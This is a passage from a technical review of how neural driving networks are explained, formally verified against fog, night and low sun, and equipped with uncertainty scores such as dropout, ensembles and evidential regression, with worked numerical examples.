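More recent work examines a network's internal features to find what it responds to, then tests the findings by changing the scene. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). The planner condenses these inputs into 384 numbers before selecting the path with the lowest predicted error from 50 candidates it generates. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so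 the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 384 numbers as a combination of at most 24 active features from a set of 384. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a red light.

An image-editing model changed one element of the camera image while the past motion and route stayed fixed, so any change in the features or the path came from the image. The team obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 with a green light changed to red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

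The next experiment amplified individual features, reran the planner and measured the change in braking. If a feature that responds to red lights helps to stop the car, amplifying it should increase braking. The direction of a feature's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about half if the two were unrelated. The correlation between them was 0.172, so a feature's response explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The link is weak, especially as the comparison covers only successful edits and the features that responded most.

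Some features reliably control braking. The strongest one increased braking in every scene tested, but it belongs to a group that is most active during fast, straight driving, so a feature's effect on the output evidently isn't enough to tell what the feature represents.

Two other results are relevant to saliency maps. When the team reran 9,000 images with three routes and two past motions, only about a third of the variation in the features involved the image, alone or in combination with the other inputs. The rest came from the route and the past motion, which no map of the image can show. In one scene, adding a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path. Gagvani and colleagues list this among the failures of their editing method, but the planner could equally have failed to respond properly to the sign, which a monitor would have to catch. All of these tests were open-loop.

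Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders on two other planners and found that features for a car ahead also affected the predicted score for obeying traffic lights. A stopped car often means a red light, but this rule fails when the road ahead is empty. Switching off three suspect features in one planner raised its overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, while the original planner without the autoencoder scored 0.524. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so the planner also drove more timidly.

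### Whether a plausible map means a safe prediction

People still mainly inspect saliency maps by eye. *TuringPAI* (2026) presents what it calls a qualitative comparison of maps for two versions of a current driving model, and notes that both highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. This is a reasonable way to look for obvious faults, but it is poor evidence that a particular prediction is safe.

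A saliency map can look right without depending much on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that some methods produce maps very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions without a trained network. Lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight much of what a reviewer hopes to see on a road.

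Maps built with more careful mathematics have the same problem. *TuringPAI* uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, so that the pixels' shares sum to the change in output. In the two-pixel example, the left pixel's share is 0.8 degrees and the right pixel's is 0.5. A second network, in which the left pixel's contribution rises to 0.8 degrees by a brightness of 0.3 and then stays flat, has the same shares. But darkening the left pixel from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the output by 0.8 degrees in the first network and doesn't change it in the second. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods of this type can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. They add that running the network repeatedly on changed inputs, as the shift test and the scene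 edits do, can work better.

A map also shows only where the network responds, not how it interprets the object there. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that had learned to swerve around construction sites in a simulator. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved. It was reacting to the cones behind the warning sign and ignoring the sign. A heatmap centred on the construction site would have looked sensible whichever lane the site was in.

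Missing objects are even harder to show on a map. One of Motzkus and Bernhard's planners gives its highest traffic-light score when the scene has no traffic light. If the planner overlooks a red light, it may give the same high score, and the map has nothing to highlight.

A planner that responds mainly to relevant road users on average may not do so in every frame. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed road users one at a time from a planner's internal description of the scene and measured how far the planned path moved. Road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. Yet in individual frames, removing the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as removing a relevant one.

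In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used recordings and three planners to test whether maps predict failures. They hid parts of the six camera images to find which regions the planned path depended on. As in earlier monitors based on attention maps, the warning signal was how the map was spread out, regardless of whether it fell on sensible objects. Three measures of spread together predicted collisions on the planned path with an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for the number and layout of objects in the scene. In new scenes, flagging the tenth of cases with the highest predicted risk caught about 40% of the worst tenth of path errors, so about 60% of the flags fell on other cases.

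That is a useful signal, though far from a dependable alarm, and it doesn't depend on how plausible the map looks. Computing one map took between about 3 and 21 minutes, depending on the planner, which is much too slow for use in a car.

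## Proving how far a disturbance can move the steering

Tests at a few fog strengths leave the strengths in between unchecked, and a gradient describes only tiny changes. Bound propagation can cover a whole range of images. It computes bounds on the outputs of each layer in turn and ends with an interval that contains every steering command the network can produce for those images. If every command in that interval is safe, the network is safe on every image in the range, including untested ones. Statistical guarantees for uncertainty scores are weaker in this respect, because they allow a fraction of exceptions.

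### How a range passes through a network

The two-pixel network from the gradient example is enough to show the steps. It computes δ = 8 max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + x₂, in degrees. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0.7 and 0.5 in a clear image, and 0.2 and 0.8 in a degraded image of the same scene. A dial s blends the clear image (s = 0) into the degraded one (s = 1), so that

$$x_1=0.7-0.5s,\qquad x_2=0.5+0.3s$$

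The quantity inside the switch, y = x₁ − 0.4, then runs from 0.3 down to −0.2. Engineers call the switch max(0, y) a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It is awkward for a proof because it bends at zero, so no single straight line describes it over the whole range. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that encloses the bend between two lines. If y lies between a negative value l and a positive value u, then

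$$a\,y\;\le\;\max(0,y)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

for any slope a from 0 to 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as the size of l, and to 0 otherwise. Here l = −0.2 and u = 0.3, so the lower line is y and the upper line is 0.6(y + 0.2). Putting these into the formula for the steering angle gives

$$2.9-3.7s\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;2.9-2.1s$$

The angle must therefore lie between −0.8 and 2.9 degrees over the whole dial. The true range is 0.68 to 2.9 degrees. A bound of this kind always contains the true range but can be wider, so a safety check based on it may reject a safe network but will never pass an unsafe one.

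Splitting the range of s tightens the bound. For s between 0 and 0.5, the ReLU stays on, so the bound is exact, at 1.05 to 2.9 degrees. For s between 0.5 and 1, the same method gives 0.65 to 1.05 degrees. The combined range is 0.65 to 2.9 degrees, which is almost the true range. A refinement called α-CROWN instead searches for the best lower slope. In this example, a slope of 0.075 gives the true lower limit of 0.68 degrees without splitting.

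A real network has thousands of ReLUs in several layers. CROWN first finds l and u for each of them, starting from the input. It then works back from the output and replaces each ReLU with whichever of its two lines keeps the bound valid, until two straight-line functions of the input remain. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues note that an exact solver could need several hours for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

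### One dial instead of thousands of pixels

Most proofs about images let every pixel vary independently within a small limit. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes such a test for DAVE-2, in which no pixel may change by more than 2 and the steering angle must stay within a target range. *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi and Rossi, 2025) also concentrates on changes too small to see. Fog and darkness change pixels by much more. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a limit loose enough to include a night-time image would also include images that no camera could take. A steering bound that covers all of these images is not very informative about night driving.

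One way out is to vary a few meaningful quantities, such as brightness and contrast, as in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019). Ghalan and colleagues adopted the idea but took their images from the CARLA simulator, which can render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

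$$B_p(s)=(1-s)\,C_p+s\,D_p,\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

C is the clear image, D is the degraded image and B is their blend, all from the same pose p (the camera's position and direction). The highway networks take 84 × 28 pixel images with three colour channels, so the dial replaces 7,056 unknowns.

The team first tried a standard fog formula, which would have needed no second image. It matched the brightness of CARLA's foggy roads fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

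The team deliberately kept the networks small. For each road, it trained a "teacher" similar to NVIDIA's PilotNet, then two smaller "students" to imitate it, one on clear weather only and one on all four conditions. Each student has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial students have 50,944 and 101,888. Adding layers while keeping the number of ReLUs the same made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so the team added capacity by widening the layers. The largest student has almost as many ReLUs as its teacher (about 107,000), which suggests that depth is as much an obstacle as size.

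### How much steering error the lane allows

The bound is in degrees, but safety depends on metres. A car with speed v and wheelbase L turns at a rate of about vδ/L for a small steering angle δ in radians. A constant steering error Δδ therefore produces a heading error that grows with time t:

$$\Delta\psi(t)=\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta\delta\,t$$

The heading error tilts the car's motion away from the lane direction, so it drifts sideways at about vΔψ. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives the formula from the fog example:

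$$y(T)=\int_0^T \frac{v^2}{L}\,\Delta\delta\,t\,dt=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

With 0.668 metres to spare on each side, the largest steering error that the car can sustain is

$$\Delta\delta=\frac{2\times3.005\times0.668}{8.94^2\times1.85^2}\approx0.0147\text{ radians}\approx0.84^\circ$$

Speed, wheelbase and lane width are measurements, but Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85 seconds to the highway laps and reused it on the arterial. It represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The formula squares this time, so its value matters a good deal. Using 1.5 seconds, roughly a driver's reaction time to a surprise, would raise the permitted error to 1.28 degrees.

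### Averaging along the route

The team computed bounds at every eighth steering command, which means one pose every 1.6 seconds or about 14 metres. At each pose they bounded the deviation $\Delta_p(s)=\delta_p(s)-\delta_p(0)$ from the command that the same network gives for the clear image. They called a network certified for a condition if the average deviation over all P poses stayed within the limit, whatever the strength at each pose:

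$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P}\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right|\le0.84^\circ$$

The check averages over frames because a single bad frame hardly moves the car. An earlier version used only the worst frame and rejected networks that drove cleanly.

The disturbance strength can vary independently at each pose, so the check includes patchy fog that is thickest wherever it does the most harm. The arterial has 133 poses, so testing ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ combinations. The bound covers all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes on one graphics processor. The team split each strength range into 16 pieces. With only four, one bound was 1.07 times the limit. α-CROWN took far longer and improved the bounds very little, since there is little to gain when only one strength varies at each pose.

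### How the bounds compared with the drives

Each network also drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre and the result of the bound check. It leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-weather | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
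| Highway, mixed | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-weather | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

All six highway results agree, but the team fitted the 1.85 seconds to highway laps, so the arterial is the better test. Four of the six arterial results agree. No certified network left its lane on either road.

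The two disagreements concern the mixed network, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either. The team found specific patterns of disturbance strength along the road that push the average deviation to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds do not explain the disagreements. No uniform strength pushes the deviation over the limit, and each lap in CARLA uses a single strength. The refusals to certify are therefore correct for the declared set of disturbances, though that set includes fog far more adverse than any the car met.

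The mismatch in the arterial results is harder to dismiss. The mixed network earned its only certificate in low sun, where the car strayed almost the full 0.668 metres allowed, and missed one at night, where it stayed within 0.30 metres. One reason for the mismatch is that the check measures only what the disturbance adds, and this network already strayed 0.40 metres in clear weather.

### Failures between the tested strengths

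For the clear-weather network on the arterial, the average deviation at full strength was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. The worst uniform strengths were lower, at s = 0.41 in fog (1.01 times the limit) and s = 0.60 in low sun (1.87 times).

Other networks also behave unexpectedly between sampled points. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line through its inputs, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice within "weak left" that evenly spaced samples had missed. Their method finds every point on a line where a ReLU switches, so it computes the output along that line exactly. This often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The blends in the steering study are also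 straight lines, so this method could probably replace the bounds there. CROWN would have a clearer advantage when two or more disturbances, such as fog and darkness, vary independently.

The car left the arterial lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, although the average deviation at full strength was within the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths, which led the check to refuse the certificate, but these can't be the cause because the car never encountered them. Something similar seems to have happened on the highway, where the clear-weather network failed in low sun although no uniform strength exceeded the limit. The team has not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths, so it is not known whether these are more dangerous than full strength.

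Averaging over a whole lap is the most likely cause. Suppose the steering is wrong by 3 degrees at two successive poses and perfect everywhere else. The car leaves its lane in about one second, but the average error over 133 poses rises by less than 0.05 degrees. Averaging hid the mistake of Codevilla's crashing network in the same way. A moving average over about two seconds would fit the derivation better, but it would need poses less than 1.6 seconds apart.

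### What the guarantee does not cover

A proof about blended images is relevant to real driving only to the extent that the blends resemble real conditions. Intermediate fog blends show the far road too clearly. In the usual model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. A distant lane marking that keeps 4% of its contrast in full fog would keep 20% in fog half as dense, but it keeps 52% in the half-strength blend. A nearby marking that keeps 90% in full fog would keep about 95% either way. Blends also misrepresent low sun, because shadows move across the road as the real sun sinks, whereas the blend darkens the road in place.

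Some conditions can't be reduced to a single adjustable setting. CARLA draws rain partly at random, so no fixed pair of images can represent it. Real photographs are difficult too, because a clear and a foggy picture from separate drives also differ in viewpoint and traffic. An image generator can produce more natural variations, and *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses one for weather effects. The proof then covers the images the generator can make, whether or not they resemble what a camera would record.

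The proof also applies only at the chosen poses. If the car drifts, its camera records the road from a different position, and those images are outside the declared set. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) contrasts this open-loop proof with a closed-loop one, which follows the car's motion over many steps and so needs a model in place of the camera. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses the closed-loop approach for lane following, in simulation and with a physical vehicle. Its camera model is a generator that turns the vehicle's state into an image, and its guarantee is partly probabilistic.

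Some arterial results are sensitive to the fitted time constant. Ghalan and colleagues report that no highway verdict changes when the constant varies within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. But on the arterial, the intermediate fog failure, at 1.01 times the limit, disappears if the constant is 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. At 1.65 seconds, the patterns that made the mixed network lose its certificates in fog and at night would also be within the limit. The arterial network was also hard to reproduce. The team trained 16 more mixed networks and drove 83 laps against a stricter limit, and none of the networks passed.

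Larger driving models are harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, of which the best combine bound propagation with repeated splitting of the problem. The test problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers tested, a design behind many current planners, had only two or three layers, and the object detector had a much smaller core network than usual. The tools can also be wrong. The winner, a descendant of CROWN, had one incorrect or unsupported result, and the tool in fourth place had 94.

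Even a correct proof applies to exact arithmetic, while the car's computer rounds its numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that pass verification but change their behaviour when they detect such rounding. This requires deliberate sabotage, and in a steering network trained without it, rounding errors are probably tiny compared with 0.84 degrees.

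### What a runtime monitor could use

The check is suited to use before deployment because it needs a clear image and a degraded image from the same pose, and a car in fog has only the foggy one. It is also too slow to run while driving, because it takes a few minutes for 133 poses, or one or two seconds per pose, and the simulated car steers five times a second. The result applies to one network, road and condition, and it doesn't provide a score that could rise before a failure.

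Some robots run such proofs while moving, but their inputs are much simpler than camera images. *Case Study* (2024) describes a small wheeled robot that navigates by laser distance measurements and computes where its neural controller could take it. For a camera-based car, it is more practical to compute the proof in advance and let the monitor use the result.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller into a large model that interprets images and instructions and a small network, with two layers of 32 units, that chooses the action. The small network receives a short summary from the large model and simple safety measurements, such as distances to obstacles. Before deployment, a verifier marks the inputs for which the small network's actions are safe, with a small, controlled chance of error. At runtime, a safety filter can overrule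 the network only outside that region. In simulated tests, the robots committed no safety violations and the filter seldom intervened.

A steering monitor could relax its alarm in the same way where a certificate exists, such as the one for the clear-weather highway network in fog. But the monitor would have to determine whether the fog is of the certified kind. The robots can check directly whether their measurements fall in the certified region, whereas a foggy camera image doesn't come with a value of s or any sign of whether it resembles the blends. The present certificates are also too weak to justify switching an alarm off, given what a lap average can hide.

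Bounds can also be used to build the monitor itself. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, started with a monitor that records the activity of selected neurons on the training images and warns when a new image produces activity outside the recorded patterns. Tiny changes in lighting set off false alarms. Cheng therefore used bound propagation to bound the values each neuron could take if a training image changed by up to a set amount, and widened the recorded patterns to include them. No image that close to a training image can then trigger a warning. On a laboratory race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 30 images a second, the lower rate would still mean a false alarm roughly every 27 seconds. Some versions had no false alarms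 but gave very few warnings.

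## How to extract uncertainty from a steering network

A car in fog has no clear image of the same scene for comparison, so an uncertainty score has to come from the live image and the network alone. Most methods run slightly different versions of the network on the same image and measure how widely the steering commands spread. Others train the network to output an estimate of its own error along with the command.

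### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units for each training image, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, so that the same image always gives the same command. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The monitor runs one image through the network T times, with different units switched off each time, and gets T slightly different commands $\hat y_t$. Their mean becomes the steering command and their variance the uncertainty score:

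$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2$$

The term 1/τ represents noise in the data. It is the same for every image, so a monitor that only compares images' scores can leave it out. In the steering network of Michelmore and colleagues, τ was 0.00328, so the term adds about 305 to every variance.

*A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2019) gives an intuitive reason why the spread should track epistemic uncertainty. Straight, well-lit roads are so common in training that the network develops redundant ways of recognising them, so the steering command barely changes when some units are missing. The network lacks this redundancy for rare scenes, so the command varies more. Gal and Ghahramani provide a mathematical argument by showing that training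 with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

A weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the spread of its steering predictions depends on the dropout rate, the share of units switched off. A higher rate generally widens the spread without changing what the network has learned. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that a sensible Bayesian estimate has to depend on the training data, which a rate chosen in advance does not. A spread of 2 degrees therefore means little until it is compared with the spreads on ordinary drives.

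The score is also noisy with few passes. If the commands follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with 5 passes, 16% with 20 and 6% with 128. Michelmore and colleagues used 128 passes, and Loquercio and colleagues used 20. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses five, but only to compute rewards during training, where errors can average out over many frames. A monitor that raises an alarm on a single high score can tolerate less noise.

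### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead train several complete networks with the same design and training data. Each starts from different random parameters and receives the images in a different order, so each reaches a different solution. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. They recommend five networks by default. Training each network on a random sample of the data, as is common with other ensembles, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

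Suppose five networks respond to one image with angles of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 degrees. The mean is 2.1 degrees and the variance is

$$\frac{0.01+0.01+0.04+0+0.04}{5}=0.02$$

so the standard deviation is 0.14 degrees. For another image, the angles are −6, 5, 1, 7 and −2 degrees. Now the mean is 1.0 degree, the variance is (49 + 16 + 0 + 36 + 9)/5 = 22, and the standard deviation is 4.69 degrees.

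Both means are ordinary steering commands, and 1.0 degree gives no sign of a problem. But unless the network that chose 1 degree happens to be right, the mean could easily be off by several degrees. In fog, a steady error of 0.84 degrees was enough to carry the simulated car out of its lane.

A low spread shows only that the networks agree, and networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. The more common objection to ensembles is that they need too many resources. *Mimir* (2025), which describes a planner, argues that training several models makes deployment much more demanding. This objection is serious for a large planner but weak for a steering network like DAVE-2, which has only about 250,000 parameters. Five copies fit easily in a car's memory, and Grewal and colleagues judged a fairly small ensemble of such networks feasible for real-time use.

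### Predicted variance

The spread of an ensemble leaves out noise that all its members have learned to expect. On a toy problem with 20 data points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of networks trained on squared error was a worse measure of uncertainty than a variance the networks had learned to predict. For that, each network needs a second output. Kendall and Gal have it output s, the logarithm of the variance, and train it with

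$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2+\tfrac12s$$

This is the loss for a variable σ from the discussion of squared error, with s = log σ². Predicting s keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. The network learns the variance from its steering errors, so nobody has to label images as uncertain. If the network is typically 2 degrees off on a certain kind of image, predicting a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 16 gives 1.51, and the correct value of 4 gives the lowest loss, 1.19.

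The same loss can make the steering worse because it can give more influence to images that the network already handles well. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted angle is (ŷ − y)/σ². An image with an error of 2 degrees and a predicted variance of 4 has a gradient of 0.5, while one with an error of 0.1 degrees and a predicted variance of 0.01 has a gradient of 10. The second image therefore has 20 times as much influence on the predicted angle during training. Under squared error, the first image would have 20 times as much influence as the second.

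In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022), a network trained this way still had not fitted a simple sine curve after 10 million updates, while one trained with squared error fitted it well in 100,000. In data about a robot sliding an object, the neglected examples were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions. In steering, they could well be the sharp curves. Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by σ raised to the power 2β and treating this weight as a constant during training. Setting β = 0 leaves the loss unchanged, while β = 1 gives each example the same influence on the prediction as it has under squared error. A value of 0.5 generally worked best.

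Even a well-trained variance output measures only aleatoric uncertainty, and on an unfamiliar image it is a guess like the steering angle itself.

### Splitting the total variance

An ensemble of networks with variance outputs can measure both kinds of uncertainty, as can one such network with dropout left on. If version t predicts an angle $\hat y_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$, the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

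If each of the five networks in the ensemble example predicts a standard deviation of 2 degrees for the image on which they agree, the total variance is 4 + 0.02 = 4.02, nearly all of it aleatoric. The networks have learned that drivers' commands vary in such scenes, and more recordings wouldn't change that. If each predicts 0.5 degrees for the image on which they disagree, the total is 0.25 + 22 = 22.25, nearly all of it epistemic, which more training data should reduce.

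Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, use the same split to predict where other vehicles will be over the next five seconds. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. They run samples from these distributions through a model of the vehicle's motion, which turns uncertainty about the controls into uncertainty about positions. They repeat this with dropout and with an ensemble. The ensemble reduced the average position error from 0.56 to 0.44 metres, while dropout reduced it only to 0.54. With either method, uncertainty correlated only weakly with error, at about 0.3.

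Aleatoric uncertainty made up most of the total in both versions. This is expected when the training and test data come from the same collection of highway recordings, and we can infer little from it about the aleatoric share on an unfamiliar road.

### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, get both kinds of uncertainty from a single network in a single pass. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which together describe how plausible each combination of mean and variance is. The three results follow directly:

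$$\text{angle}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The output ν works like a count of imaginary observations that support the predicted angle, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ν grows. The training loss has one term that rewards a good fit to the drivers' commands and another, |y − γ|(2ν + α) times a chosen constant, that penalises outputs indicating a lot of evidence when the predicted angle is wrong.

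Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a gap in the mathematics. The fit depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, and different pairs can give the same value. With α = 3, for example:

| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

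Both rows fit the data equally well and have the same total variance, but the values of its two components are swapped. The penalty doesn't provide an evidence-based way to choose between the rows either, because it favours the lower ν whenever any error remains.

In practice, the epistemic value tends to rise for inputs far from the training data. Meinert and colleagues trace this to the early stages of training, when large errors push ν down quickly, so the value mostly reflects how fast the network learned that kind of example. They call the method a heuristic and conclude that only relative changes in its epistemic values are meaningful. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to artificial data, the aleatoric formula gave at most about 0.7.

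A monitor can work with relative values, provided someone sets its threshold on real drives. Single-pass methods also remain attractive in robotics. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) use evidential regression to guide robots up staircases because they consider ensembles too slow. The predicted uncertainties matched the errors well on the training data but were too small on test data, so the team rescaled them using a separate set of recordings.

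### Passing camera noise through a trained network

Loquercio and colleagues developed a method that works on already trained networks. It takes the camera's noise level, from a data sheet or a measurement, and carries that noise through the network to the steering angle. Each unit then has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. For a layer that outputs weighted sums of its inputs, the method multiplies the input variances by the squared weights and adds them up. Other kinds of layer have similar rules.

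Suppose each pixel in the two-pixel network from the gradient example, δ = 8 max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + x₂, has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With both pixels at 0.5, the variance of the angle is 64 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0065, a standard deviation of about 0.08 degrees. For small noise, the variance is roughly the sum of each pixel's noise variance times its squared gradient, so the "data uncertainty" here measures local sensitivity, or how strongly camera noise moves the steering.

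To add epistemic uncertainty, the method runs the whole calculation T times with dropout on. The total variance is the average of the T propagated variances plus the variance of the T predicted angles. If the network never had dropout, the team tries 20 dropout rates on labelled images and keeps the one whose variances best match the actual errors.

One study compared four methods on the same steering network design, using real road images recorded for Udacity's self-driving project. It measured the steering error and how well the predicted variances fitted the errors. Lower numbers are better for both. Predicted variance combined with dropout had the best fit (−1.1) but the largest steering error (0.11), as Seitzer's analysis would suggest. Dropout alone steered better (0.09) but had the worst fit (−0.72). The study's new method came close to the best result on both measures, with a steering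 error of 0.09 and a fit of −1.0, and it was the only one that needed no retraining.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, it treats the units in a layer as independent, although they share inputs. If two units both copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the noise cancels exactly, but the method adds the two variances. Second, camera noise is only a small part of aleatoric uncertainty. Fog can hide a lane marking without changing the noise figure on the camera's data sheet. The calculated data uncertainty can even fall as information disappears. In the two-pixel network, darkening the left pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 closes the switch and reduces the propagated noise from 0.08 to 0.01 degrees.

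An earlier workshop version of the work, Segú, Loquercio and Scaramuzza (2019), *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, reports both parts of the uncertainty for real images. On a nearly straight road, the standard deviation was 0.9 degrees from the model and 1.1 degrees from camera noise. The image with the highest total uncertainty came from a sharp turn, with 26 degrees from the model and 4.3 from camera noise. The uncertainty was high because sharp turns are rare in the training data, but the predicted angle was very accurate, so an alarm would have been false.

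### Steering as a choice between bins

Michelmore and colleagues also trained a version of PilotNet that chooses from 200 bins, each 0.25 degrees wide, covering −25 to +25 degrees. The network computes a raw score $z_c$ for each bin, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The highest of these numbers is an unreliable measure of the network's confidence, because it can be close to 100% on images far from the training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these can become very large on such images because training hasn't limited them there. With two bins, a difference of 2 gives the leading bin 88%, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995%.

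Gal and Ghahramani point out that a single pass also hides uncertainty in the scores themselves. Suppose two dropout passes give score differences of +10 and −6 between two bins. The average difference is 2, which softmax turns into 88% for the leading bin. Averaging the probabilities from the two passes instead gives 50%, which much better reflects that the passes favor different bins.

With T passes, three measures are available. The *variation ratio* is the share of passes whose top bin differs from the most common top bin. If that bin comes first in f of the T passes, then

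$$\text{variation ratio}=1-\frac fT$$

*Predictive entropy* measures how widely the average probabilities $\bar p_c$ spread over the bins:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c$$

It is 0 when one bin has all the probability and 5.3 when 200 bins share it equally. *Mutual information* subtracts the average entropy of the separate passes:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The remaining entropy comes from disagreement between passes. Two scenes with two bins, left and right, show the difference. One is the earlier example of debris in the lane, which half the drivers passed on the left and half on the right. The other is a road unlike anything in the training data.

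| | Debris in the lane | Unfamiliar road |
|---|---|---|
| Separate passes | All give 51% left, 49% right | Half give 90% left, half give 90% right |
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of a pass | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.37 |
| Variation ratio | 0 | 0.5 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between these scenes. Mutual information is high only on the unfamiliar road, so it is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Michelmore and colleagues found it the most promising of the three for predicting crashes. However, it would not be high for the debris. Bins do help with the debris, because the network can steer to one side instead of averaging the two.

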